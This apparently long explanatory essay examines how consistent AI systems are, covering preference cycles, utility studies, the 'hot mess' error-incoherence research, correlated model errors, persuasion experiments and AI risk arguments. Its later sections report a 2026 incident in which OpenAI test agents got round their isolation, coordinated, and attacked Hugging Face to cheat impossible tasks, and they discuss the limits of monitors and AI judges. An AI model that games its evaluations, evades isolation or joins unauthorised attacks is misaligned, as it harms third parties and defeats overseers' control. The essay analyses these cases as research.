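People are sensitive to wording too. A patient may agree to an operation with 90% survival but refuse one with 10% mortality. People also tend to favour options near the top of a printed list. In 2024 Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues compared language models with known human reactions to changes in survey questions. The models often failed to react as people do, and they also changed their answers when questions contained typing errors, which barely affect people. So people and models are both inconsistent, but different changes to a question affect them.

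### Giving the same answer every time

A fixed program has no noise, so it repeats its answers, but those answers can still contradict one another. A program that always gives rain a probability of 0.60 and no rain a probability of 0.55 loses 0.15 every time it bets on both at those prices.

Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, and 95% of its answers were identical in all five attempts. Averaging the attempts made the forecasts only slightly more consistent, because there was little random variation to remove. The contradictions mostly recurred from one attempt to the next.

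Conversely, a system's answers can vary but agree on average. To tell these cases apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had equally large gaps overall. GLM's gaps seemed to come mostly from the wording, so averaging its answers across wordings should reduce them, but more of Gemini's gaps remained in every wording. The comparison used only 83 cases, and the estimates for the two models overlap.

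*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) points out that training for "self-consistency" rewards a model for giving the same answer each time it attempts a question, not for giving compatible answers to related questions. A model that always answered two related questions with 0.60 and 0.55 could earn the full reward even if those answers contradicted each other.

It is harder to say whether people or models are more likely to give the same answer twice. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times on every model and found that the answers varied very little, so they had to ask the models to describe a spread of responses before comparing them with people. But the human spread came from many different people, so it does not show how much one person's answers would vary from day to day. The variation in a model's answers also depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls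 how often the model picks a less likely token.

Models also contradict themselves partly because people question them in separate conversations. A person who has just said rain is 60% likely will usually remember that when asked about the chance of a dry day, but a model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answer. When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions about a share's next-day return in a single query, GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared.

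## Do systems become more consistent as they become more capable?

Larger and newer models tended to give less contradictory probabilities, but this may only reflect how companies train them. Some theorists think there is a deeper reason. They argue that inconsistency leaves an agent worse off by its own standards, so a capable agent will stop being inconsistent, though their argument is mostly about preferences rather than probabilities.

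### An agent that pays to go in circles

Suppose a courier company uses a program to buy and sell its vans. The program compares any two vans on price, range and size, and prefers the one that is better on at least two of the three.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Range | B | C | A |
| Size | C | A | B |

The rule seems sensible, but it makes the program prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the company owns van A, the program will pay a dealer 100 euros to swap it for C, another 100 to swap C for B, and another 100 to swap B for A. The company then has its original van and 300 euros less, and the dealer can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump, and the equivalent for probabilities is a Dutch book.

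Coherent preferences rule this out. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines them by two conditions. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When both conditions hold, each outcome can have a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. No three numbers would work for the vans, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

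An agent that faces uncertainty also needs a rule for choosing between gambles. It maximises expected utility if it picks the gamble with the highest average utility, as Muehlhauser's imagined machine would.

Omohundro argued in 2008 that a self-improving system would find and remove faults like the van program's, because money it wastes can't go towards its goals. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that a system much better than people at achieving its goals should detect any waste of its resources that people can see. Both expect capable agents to end up acting as if they maximised expected utility.

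### Which steps the critics reject

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that a very capable agent would look to us as if it maximised expected utility. But in a 2018 essay he argued that this tells us little about its goals, and does not show that it pursues a goal in the world, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, we could give a utility of 1 to the sequence in which the van program swaps A for C, C for B and B for A, and 0 to every other sequence. By that measure, the program did perfectly. The swaps look foolish only if we assume that what matters is the van and the money at the end.

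In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to an earlier step, the claim that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid such losses. Suppose a man cannot choose between a job as a lawyer and a job as a pianist. If he were indifferent, an extra 1,000 euros a year would make him choose the lawyer's job, but many people in his position still couldn't choose. Their preferences are incomplete, which seems to expose them to a loss. Such a person might give up the better-paid lawyer's job to be a pianist, then give that up to be a lawyer at the old salary, and so lose 1,000 euros a year.

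He can avoid this by never taking an option he considers worse than one he has already turned down. He turned down the better-paid lawyer's job when he became a pianist, so the rule stops him from taking the same job at lower pay. He loses nothing, even though he still has no complete ranking of the two careers.

Adam Bales, also a philosopher, argued in a 2023 paper that avoiding exploitation does not imply that an advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility. One reason to doubt the inference is that a money pump requires a dealer who makes the right offers in the right order. A van program that never meets such a dealer can keep its cycle of preferences without losing money, and finding and removing the cycle might take more computation than it saves.

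These replies do not refute all of the original argument. A cycle that keeps losing money is a fault by almost any standard, and a capable system that noticed one would have a reason to fix it. But the theory does not predict how consistent a system will become, or how soon, so researchers have to measure it.

### Do language models have a single ranking?

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of things that might happen, such as the model receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the descriptions in both orders.

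The team then looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time.

They also tried to describe all of a model's choices with one set of utilities. Because models do not always repeat their answers, the team gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

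Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1 and y of 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. This formula cannot produce a cycle in a model's usual choices, so it fits badly if the model's preferences often go round in circles. It predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

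More capable models also came closer to maximising expected utility. They valued a gamble at nearly the average of its possible results, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of a future election. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

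One result is harder to reconcile with the idea that models become more consistent as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum received after t months is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its face value. This type of curve fitted more capable models better, which the team takes as a sign that such models give weight to the distant future.

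Hyperbolic discounting also makes people change their minds. For an agent with a k of 0.2, a payment of $1,150 in one month is worth 1,150/1.2, or about $958, so it takes $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by a year, the $1,000 is worth about $294 and the $1,150 about $319, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When the year is up, it will take the $1,000 instead. An agent that discounted by a fixed percentage each month would never reverse its plan like this. So if the curve also describes what these models would choose at later dates, they have moved closer to a well-known human inconsistency as they became more capable.

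### Stated preferences and real ones

A low rate of cycles is weak evidence that a model wants anything, because a program that always chose the alphabetically first description would never produce a cycle.

Critics have also questioned how *Utility Engineering* handles the order of options. Some models tend to choose whichever option is in a certain position. If a model always answers "A", then asking in both orders makes it choose each outcome half the time, which the paper counts as indifference. It compares this to a person who doesn't care and takes the first option. That is reasonable when the model has no preference, but averaging the two orders could also hide a strong effect of the wording.

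One critic reran the team's code with GPT-4o-mini, asking it to choose between receiving $30 and a stranger being saved from a terminal illness. The model chose the money 68% of the time when the options were in one order and almost never when they were reversed. One of the researchers replied that the model always chose the stranger being saved when he tried it.

GPT-4o-mini's explanations for choosing the money suggest that it had read the options as two pieces of news, not as a choice in which taking the money meant letting someone die. The critic therefore reworded each option to state what would happen to everyone involved, and the model then nearly always saved the life. The rewording also reduced some of the paper's most widely discussed differences in how models seemed to value people by nationality or religion. Mazeika and colleagues had reported, for example, that GPT-4o would trade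 roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The team had tested other changes of wording by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions among long records of programming work. The utilities remained highly correlated. But none of these changes added information about what happened to the people in the option the model rejected. The correlation would also stay high if every difference in utility between outcomes were halved. A model's ranking may therefore be fairly stable even though the sizes of its preferences depend on the question.

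People usually show what they want by working for it. In *Do LLMs have desires*, researchers used paired choices to rank outcomes by how much each of seven models preferred them, then gave the models four writing tasks, including persuasive essays and translations from Chinese. They told each model that doing well would lead to an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its ranking. Three other models judged the writing.

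No model wrote reliably better on any task when success would bring about an outcome it had said it preferred. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. Telling the models to try harder improved their work on all four tasks, so they could have done better. They had also processed the outcomes, since overall they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, such as biological weapons.

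The researchers conclude that paired choices do not reveal desires that motivate a model. This conclusion may be too strong. Developers train models to do good work for everyone, as a professional translator does even for a client whose cause bores her. A preference that does not affect a model's effort might still affect which of two actions it takes.

Researchers could look for inconsistency in a model's decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely the unknown facts are and what it would decide, then calculate which weights on the possible errors would best explain its decisions. For example, a model that recommends treatment whenever the probability of an illness is above 10% acts as if missing a case were nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. If its decisions about similar patients implied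 that missing a case was only twice as bad, its preferences would be inconsistent, even if it never contradicted itself when ranking outcomes.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, proposed that smarter agents tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". He pointed out that people, the smartest creatures we know of, pursue conflicting goals and sabotage their own plans.

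He tested this by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, living creatures, famous people and organisations. Without knowing his hypothesis, five people then ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence. Within each category, the raters judged the more intelligent entries to be less coherent.

The survey measures opinion, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. This may be partly because the question asked both how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat scores well on both. A large company has many goals, so it scores badly on the first even if its departments work well together. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that a clever plan may look incoherent to someone who does not understand it.

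The result for organisations may come partly from how the raters' colleague chose them. If organisations become famous by being either very clever or very well coordinated, the clever ones on a list of famous organisations will tend to be less coordinated than the others, even if the two qualities are unrelated in general.

A less coherent agent would not necessarily achieve less. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently therefore has an effectiveness of 50, compared with 9 for an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90%.

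### Measuring how errors vary

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on working systems. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts, much as the earlier example of the clinician separated bias from scatter:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. The error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

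error-incoherence = variance / error

If we write the right answer to a two-option question as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), a wrong answer is off by 1 in both places, so its squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. A model that is right in 90% of its attempts has an average squared error of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Its average answer is (0.9, 0.1), which is off by 0.1 in both places, so the squared bias is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and the remaining 0.18 is variance.

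| Attempts that are right | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

On a single question of this type, error-incoherence equals the share of attempts that are right, so the better model always scores as more incoherent. A model that is right 99% of the time has far less variance than one that guesses, but its bias is smaller by an even larger factor.

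Error-incoherence is more informative when measured over many questions. For questions with two options, it is the chance that a model will answer correctly when asked again a question chosen at random from its wrong answers. Two models may both be right 90% of the time, but one always misses the same ten questions in every hundred, which gives it an error-incoherence of 0, while the other misses each question in a tenth of its attempts, which gives it 0.9.

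Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version of the measure, but got similar results with squared error. They chose tasks with a definite target because bias is undefined without one.

| Test | What the system does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers hard multiple-choice questions in science | The correct answer |
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on general knowledge | The correct answer |
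| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs real software | Code that passes every test |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions about, for instance, its own survival | The answer labelled as safe |
| Artificial task | Predicts steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface | The lowest point |

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 series. The team collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three attempts with each set.

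### Longer reasoning and larger models

The team sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. The longer the reasoning, the larger the share of the error that came from variance. They found the same pattern on the software tasks, where they counted actions instead of measuring reasoning length. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time the team repeated a question about being disconnected.

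Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the team compared the model's longer and shorter attempts at each question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent.

This control removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. Suppose a short argument can make only two of a question's four options seem right, while a longer one can support any of the four. Long attempts will then produce more varied answers because of how the question is built, even if long reasoning doesn't make the model less stable.

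Another of the team's experiments suggests that longer reasoning does not by itself make errors more incoherent. When the team gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may often be a symptom of trouble, just as a student who has lost the thread of a proof tends to write more.

The results for size are more mixed. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when squared bias and variance both fall. If squared bias drops from 0.6 to 0.2 and variance from 0.4 to 0.3,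 the share from variance rises from 40% to 60%.

Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

Mistakes in the answer keys could account for part of the trend on easy questions. The team assumed the keys were correct. If a key marks the wrong option as correct, a perfect model will give the same "wrong" answer every time. As a model improves, its real errors disappear and these false ones remain, so its errors will seem more consistent.

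For the artificial task, the team trained networks of 47,000 to 5 million weights to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. Each network then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps. Larger networks ended up closer to the target, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The team interprets this to mean that the networks learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

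Critics reply that the small networks missed the lowest point because they could not do the calculation well enough, not because they had a wrong goal. The measure counts any repeated miss as bias, whatever its cause. A person who always hits the left side of a dartboard may be aiming there or may just throw badly.

### Averaging several attempts

If errors vary between attempts, combining attempts should help. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options across groups of up to 32 answers. As expected from theory, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same.

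For the model in the table that is right half the time, averaging eight attempts would cut the variance from 0.5 to 0.0625 and the error-incoherence from 50% to about 11%. The model would be much more consistent, but its squared bias would still be 0.5 because averaging adds no information about which option is right. The total error would therefore fall only from 1 to 0.5625.

Averaging is also hard to use outside a test. A program can answer an exam question several times, say eight, and average the answers, but it can't average actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a company's database or sending an email. The team expects other ways of correcting errors, such as going back over earlier steps, to have an effect similar to averaging, and suggests this may be one reason larger reasoning budgets helped.

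### What the measure leaves out

Many critics objected to the measure's original name, "incoherence". A stopped clock is perfectly coherent by this standard because it always gives the same answer, even though that answer is usually wrong. A nearly perfect model can score close to 1, the incoherent end of the scale. Neither score has much to do with whether a system contradicts itself or has preferences that form a cycle.

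The measure also compares separate attempts, so it cannot show whether a system is consistent within one of them. Suppose someone tells an agent to book the cheapest flight. In one run it searches dozens of websites and finds the fastest flight, and in another it searches dozens and finds the one with the most legroom. Its errors vary between runs, but it pursues a single aim throughout each run.

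Some variation is useful. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a novelist who asks a model for ten plots wants ten different ones. Variation is rarely useful in the tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* because each has one right answer, but much of the work people give to AI has more than one.

The team accepted part of this criticism. They revised the paper and a blog post about it, adopted the name "error-incoherence", and made clearer that they were measuring the make-up of errors rather than their number. One of them said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name.

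They still think the make-up of errors matters. They argue that companies work hard to make models fail less often but put little effort into whether the remaining failures are consistent. If those failures differ each time, they are less likely to add up to the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. The researchers make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. They believe their tasks contained little of this kind of error, but expect it to become the main part of total error as models improve if developers specify goals badly.

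Critics also consider the result for long reasoning unsurprising. Harder tasks leave more room for slips but give no obvious reason for wrong goals to become more common, so slips should make up a larger share of error. Hägele and colleagues agree that greater variation in errors on complex tasks is perhaps unsurprising, but consider it worth establishing by experiment. The two-option example slightly supports them, because lower accuracy on a single question of that type means lower error-incoherence, so the formula alone would not make harder questions look more incoherent.

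### Longer tasks

Another objection is that a system can't finish a long task unless its actions fit together. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of tasks that require 100 correct steps. One that is right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%. Developers want agents that can work for hours or days, so they have a strong reason to make them more reliable at each step.

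This is compatible with what Hägele and colleagues found, because the objection is about how often agents fail, while error-incoherence is about whether they fail in the same way. The better agent in the example fails on 10% of the tasks instead of 63%, but its failures may still come at a different step each time.

The team did its research in the summer of 2025, and newer models can take on much longer tasks. The evidence from 2026 is less systematic. The ten failed reruns of Claude's enzyme search show that the results of a long task can still vary widely. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, however, many of OpenAI's agents joined in the same unauthorised activity, which looks more like a shared error than separate errors. But those agents were in contact with each other, so they do not count as independent attempts.

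To test whether the 2025 result holds for current agents, researchers would need to give one agent the same day-long task at least 30 times, with no contact between runs, and check whether the failed runs went wrong in the same way.

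## Do these differences change the risks from advanced systems?

A machine that contradicts itself or shares every human bias can still be dangerous. The best-known argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity is about a system's abilities and goals, so it applies to any kind of mind.

### The argument for risk

Sotala sees a danger that people will create minds whose goals are very different from humanity's, and that these minds will together end up with more optimisation power than humanity has. By optimisation power he means an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which includes its allies and resources. He also thinks there is a strong possibility that only a very narrow range of goals, if achieved, would lead to a world most people would like. If so, a goal that nobody chose with great care would probably be a bad one. Even minds that aren't hostile could harm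 people as a side effect of pursuing their goals, as a company harms frogs when it drains a marsh to build houses.

This argument doesn't require a new kind of intelligence. Imagine 10,000 uploaded copies of an ambitious general, each running ten times as fast as a living person and all wanting the general in power. Each copy has a human mind with human biases, and speed and numbers are differences of degree, but most people would have good reason to fear them. AlphaZero, by contrast, may have ideas about chess that no person has had, but it can't harm anyone with them because it can only choose chess moves.

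A difference in kind could still matter if it gave systems more power, or if it made bad goals more likely or harder to notice.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, argues that an AI strongly superior to people on only one or two dimensions might have a decisive advantage. Speed could be one such dimension. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, whereas the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if imitating one firing took a thousand switches in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this to illustrate what physics allows, not as a forecast. They also cite the Spanish conquistadors as people who turned fairly small advantages in technology and planning into dominance. Smallpox and local allies also helped the Spaniards, so the example is not only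 about intelligence, but it shows that one group can overpower another that has the same kind of mind.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, whose effects took decades to spread because firms and institutions had to adapt. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people can keep control of capable systems by limiting their power. They also doubt that a system with a badly wrong goal would be given important jobs, because a company would normally see it fail at small ones first.

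Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not depend on machines having a human kind of mind either. It is mostly about how people will use and restrain machines. But they also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Can machines exploit human weaknesses?

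Sotala suggested that a mind without our biases would reason more reliably than we do and might also exploit our biases. Persuasion is a good test of this idea, because people have practised it for thousands of years and some do it for a living.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and several groups of people persuaded others over 18,978 conversations. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to a non-political chat, and how many more points the AI systems moved it.

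| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the increase could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

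In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more and faster, rather than from the advantage Sotala described. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the policy experiments, the AI had instructions to provide information, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well for both people and machines. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. This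 is a difference of degree, since a debater who could write that much good text as quickly might have done as well.

However, the study also found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and that participants were largely unable to tell which speakers were making things up. One possible reason is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong a case is. If so, any system that produces a lot of text will benefit from this bias, even if it has no knowledge of the bias and has many biases of its own.

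Most of the AI's effect on opinion also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later. By then, the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. Any effect on a new donation was also too small to detect after four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the software stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, though a real campaign could use it.

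The study therefore counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's general expectation about trained people, but it doesn't test their exact prediction. Agreeing with a policy, or giving away part of a £1 bonus, is very different from acting seriously against one's own interests. The humans also worked alone, not in teams with software.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copying gives machines an advantage in numbers, and sharing weights, as Hinton explained, lets them pool what they learn. But copies can also share errors. Suppose a hospital has two programs check each prescription, and each misses 1% of dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, both will miss about one dangerous prescription in 10,000. If they are copies that always miss the same ones, the second check catches nothing new, and both will miss one in 100.

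In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this with small language models that bet on the answers to factual questions. They used the correlation between the models' errors to calculate how many independent forecasters a group is worth, just as 10,000 readings from the doctor's drifting scanner were worth only about 100 independent ones. Copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be worth hardly more. The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones.

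Training on human preferences seems to be part of the cause. Begin and colleagues compared two models before and after this stage, and the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the model with 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion. Accuracy also rose, so developers have a reason to keep using this training even if it makes copies more alike.

Different companies' models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models were more alike in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

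These figures do not show that machines are more alike than people are, because neither study of shared errors measured how alike people's errors were on the same questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the comparison. If two people who have never met take a test, and each has a 90% chance of answering correctly on the easy half of the questions and a 50% chance on the hard half, their errors will have a correlation of 0.19 simply because both find the same questions hard. Most people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong also give the same wrong answer.

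The problem is worse for some estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It measures each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By that measure, two perfect forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would be identical on every toss. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

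A society that gives the work of thousands of people to copies of one model will lose some variety. A thousand copies may all misread the same type of medical scan, which a thousand doctors trained at different schools would not do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest evidence about how copies behave together comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The company meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra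 and Greenblatt, 2026).

Large groups of people find it hard to cooperate because each member can free-ride, leaving the work to the others. If a job costs one person 10 euros and brings 1 euro to each of 1,000 members, the group gains 990 euros but the person who does it loses 9. Sotala predicted that copies with the same goals could avoid this problem, and that a copy might accept its own deletion if the others survived. The agents behaved partly like this. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, and some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. When one agent hesitated, another reminded it of its promise and argued that hundreds of others would benefit.

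But the agents' cooperation was far from perfect. They argued over shared resources, took actions that others had asked them to postpone, and once mixed up who had sent a message. One agent announced a risky step and gave the rest about 40 seconds to object. The agents eventually invented rules for ownership and vetoes, and a way to prove who had written a message, much as people in a large organisation would.

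It is also unclear how much of this happened because the agents were copies. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, says that the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Agents therefore didn't need identical weights to join in. He also notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so they may have learned to cooperate there.

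The agents shared at least one large mistake. Within hours they had a cheat that would probably have worked, but they spent much of the following days trying to get round a check that OpenAI had not set up. They believed that the scoring program would read a record of their work and disqualify them. They had read the same paper about the test and repeated the idea to each other, so the error could have spread the way a rumour does among people.

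According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The attack's scale and persistence support her concern, but the agents were trying to pass a test, not to control anything, and many lacked a clear idea of how the attack would help. The incident fits part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since better isolation, an ordinary security measure, might have prevented it. But it is hard to reconcile with their expectation that companies will find serious faults while the stakes are low, because it harmed another company even though it was only a test.

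### What overseers can look for

Pierucci and colleagues warn that people can build monitors only for dangers they can specify, such as deception, harmful intent and the pursuit of power. If a model relied on a distinction that people have no concept for, a monitor might miss the resulting behaviour. Nobody has yet found a harmful case of this. But overseers have already been unable to see how models detect a familiar category, as with the networks that could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Developers also report that the reasoning their models write out is becoming a less reliable guide to what the models will do.

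In the Hugging Face case, familiar categories were enough to describe the agents' behavior. They wrote openly about cheating and often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One called it malicious and refused to take part. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, even when they were trying to fool the scoring program.

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work. Reading the messages and files alone, at 30 seconds each, would take one person nearly 600 hours, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt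 had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change.

Using one AI to check another brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges scored weaker models too highly, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Even a completely honest monitor could therefore approve the failures that most need catching.

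Most of the difficulty in reviewing the agents' records is one of degree. With enough time, a few careful people could have read everything the agents wrote. But agents can produce records faster than people can read them, so in practice overseers will depend on machines to review them, even if people could understand everything in them.

### Is a more consistent system safer?

Hägele and colleagues' "hot mess" results suggest that failures on hard tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would change the risk but not always reduce it.

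Erratic failures are hard to find in advance. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in one run out of 10,000. A developer who tests it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then run it a million times a day, it will delete the wrong files about 100 times a day. A steady error is easier to catch if the tests include the situation that triggers it, because it will appear every time. Otherwise, more testing of the same type will not help.

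A system with a steady wrong goal is also dangerous because it keeps working towards that goal when something gets in the way. An agent that deletes files by accident will not look for another method after someone locks the folder, but one whose goal is to delete them may. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were closer to the second type. They kept trying for days to get past obstacles, although their individual attempts were often badly planned. One incident can't show how common this is, but it shows that an agent can make erratic decisions while pursuing a fairly steady aim.

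Whether consistency makes a system safer depends on the system's goals. If those goals are good, consistency helps. A model that reliably follows a rule against deleting customers' records is safer and more predictable than one that a clever message can persuade to break it. Consistent probabilities also help, because an agent whose probabilities contradict each other will make poor plans even if its goals are good.

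If a system's goals are bad, consistency makes it more dangerous. A model that ranks human lives by nationality might do harm in only some conversations if its ranking changes with the wording of the question. If it applied the ranking in every decision, it would do harm in all of them and be harder to argue out of it. A consistent agent with bad goals may also behave well in tests because doing so serves those goals.

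A company can't make its system safe just by making it more consistent, and deliberately making it less consistent would be a poor safeguard. Inconsistency might not prevent a system with a bad goal from doing a great deal of damage, and it would make a system with a good goal less useful and easier to manipulate. Consistency is most valuable once people have some independent reason to trust the system's goals.

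### How well can people predict such a mind?

People predict what others will do by drawing on what they know about themselves. Sotala notes that the brain systems we use to model other people overlap with those that process information about ourselves. This method can fail even when people predict their own behavior, since someone who is calm tends to overestimate how much self-control they will have when angry. A mind that differs from ours by more than a mood should be even harder to predict this way.

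GPT-4's uneven arithmetic is a small example, since we would expect a person who can multiply by 9/5 to be able to multiply by 7/5 too. A manager who made a similar assumption about an AI's judgement might give it a job it could not do safely.

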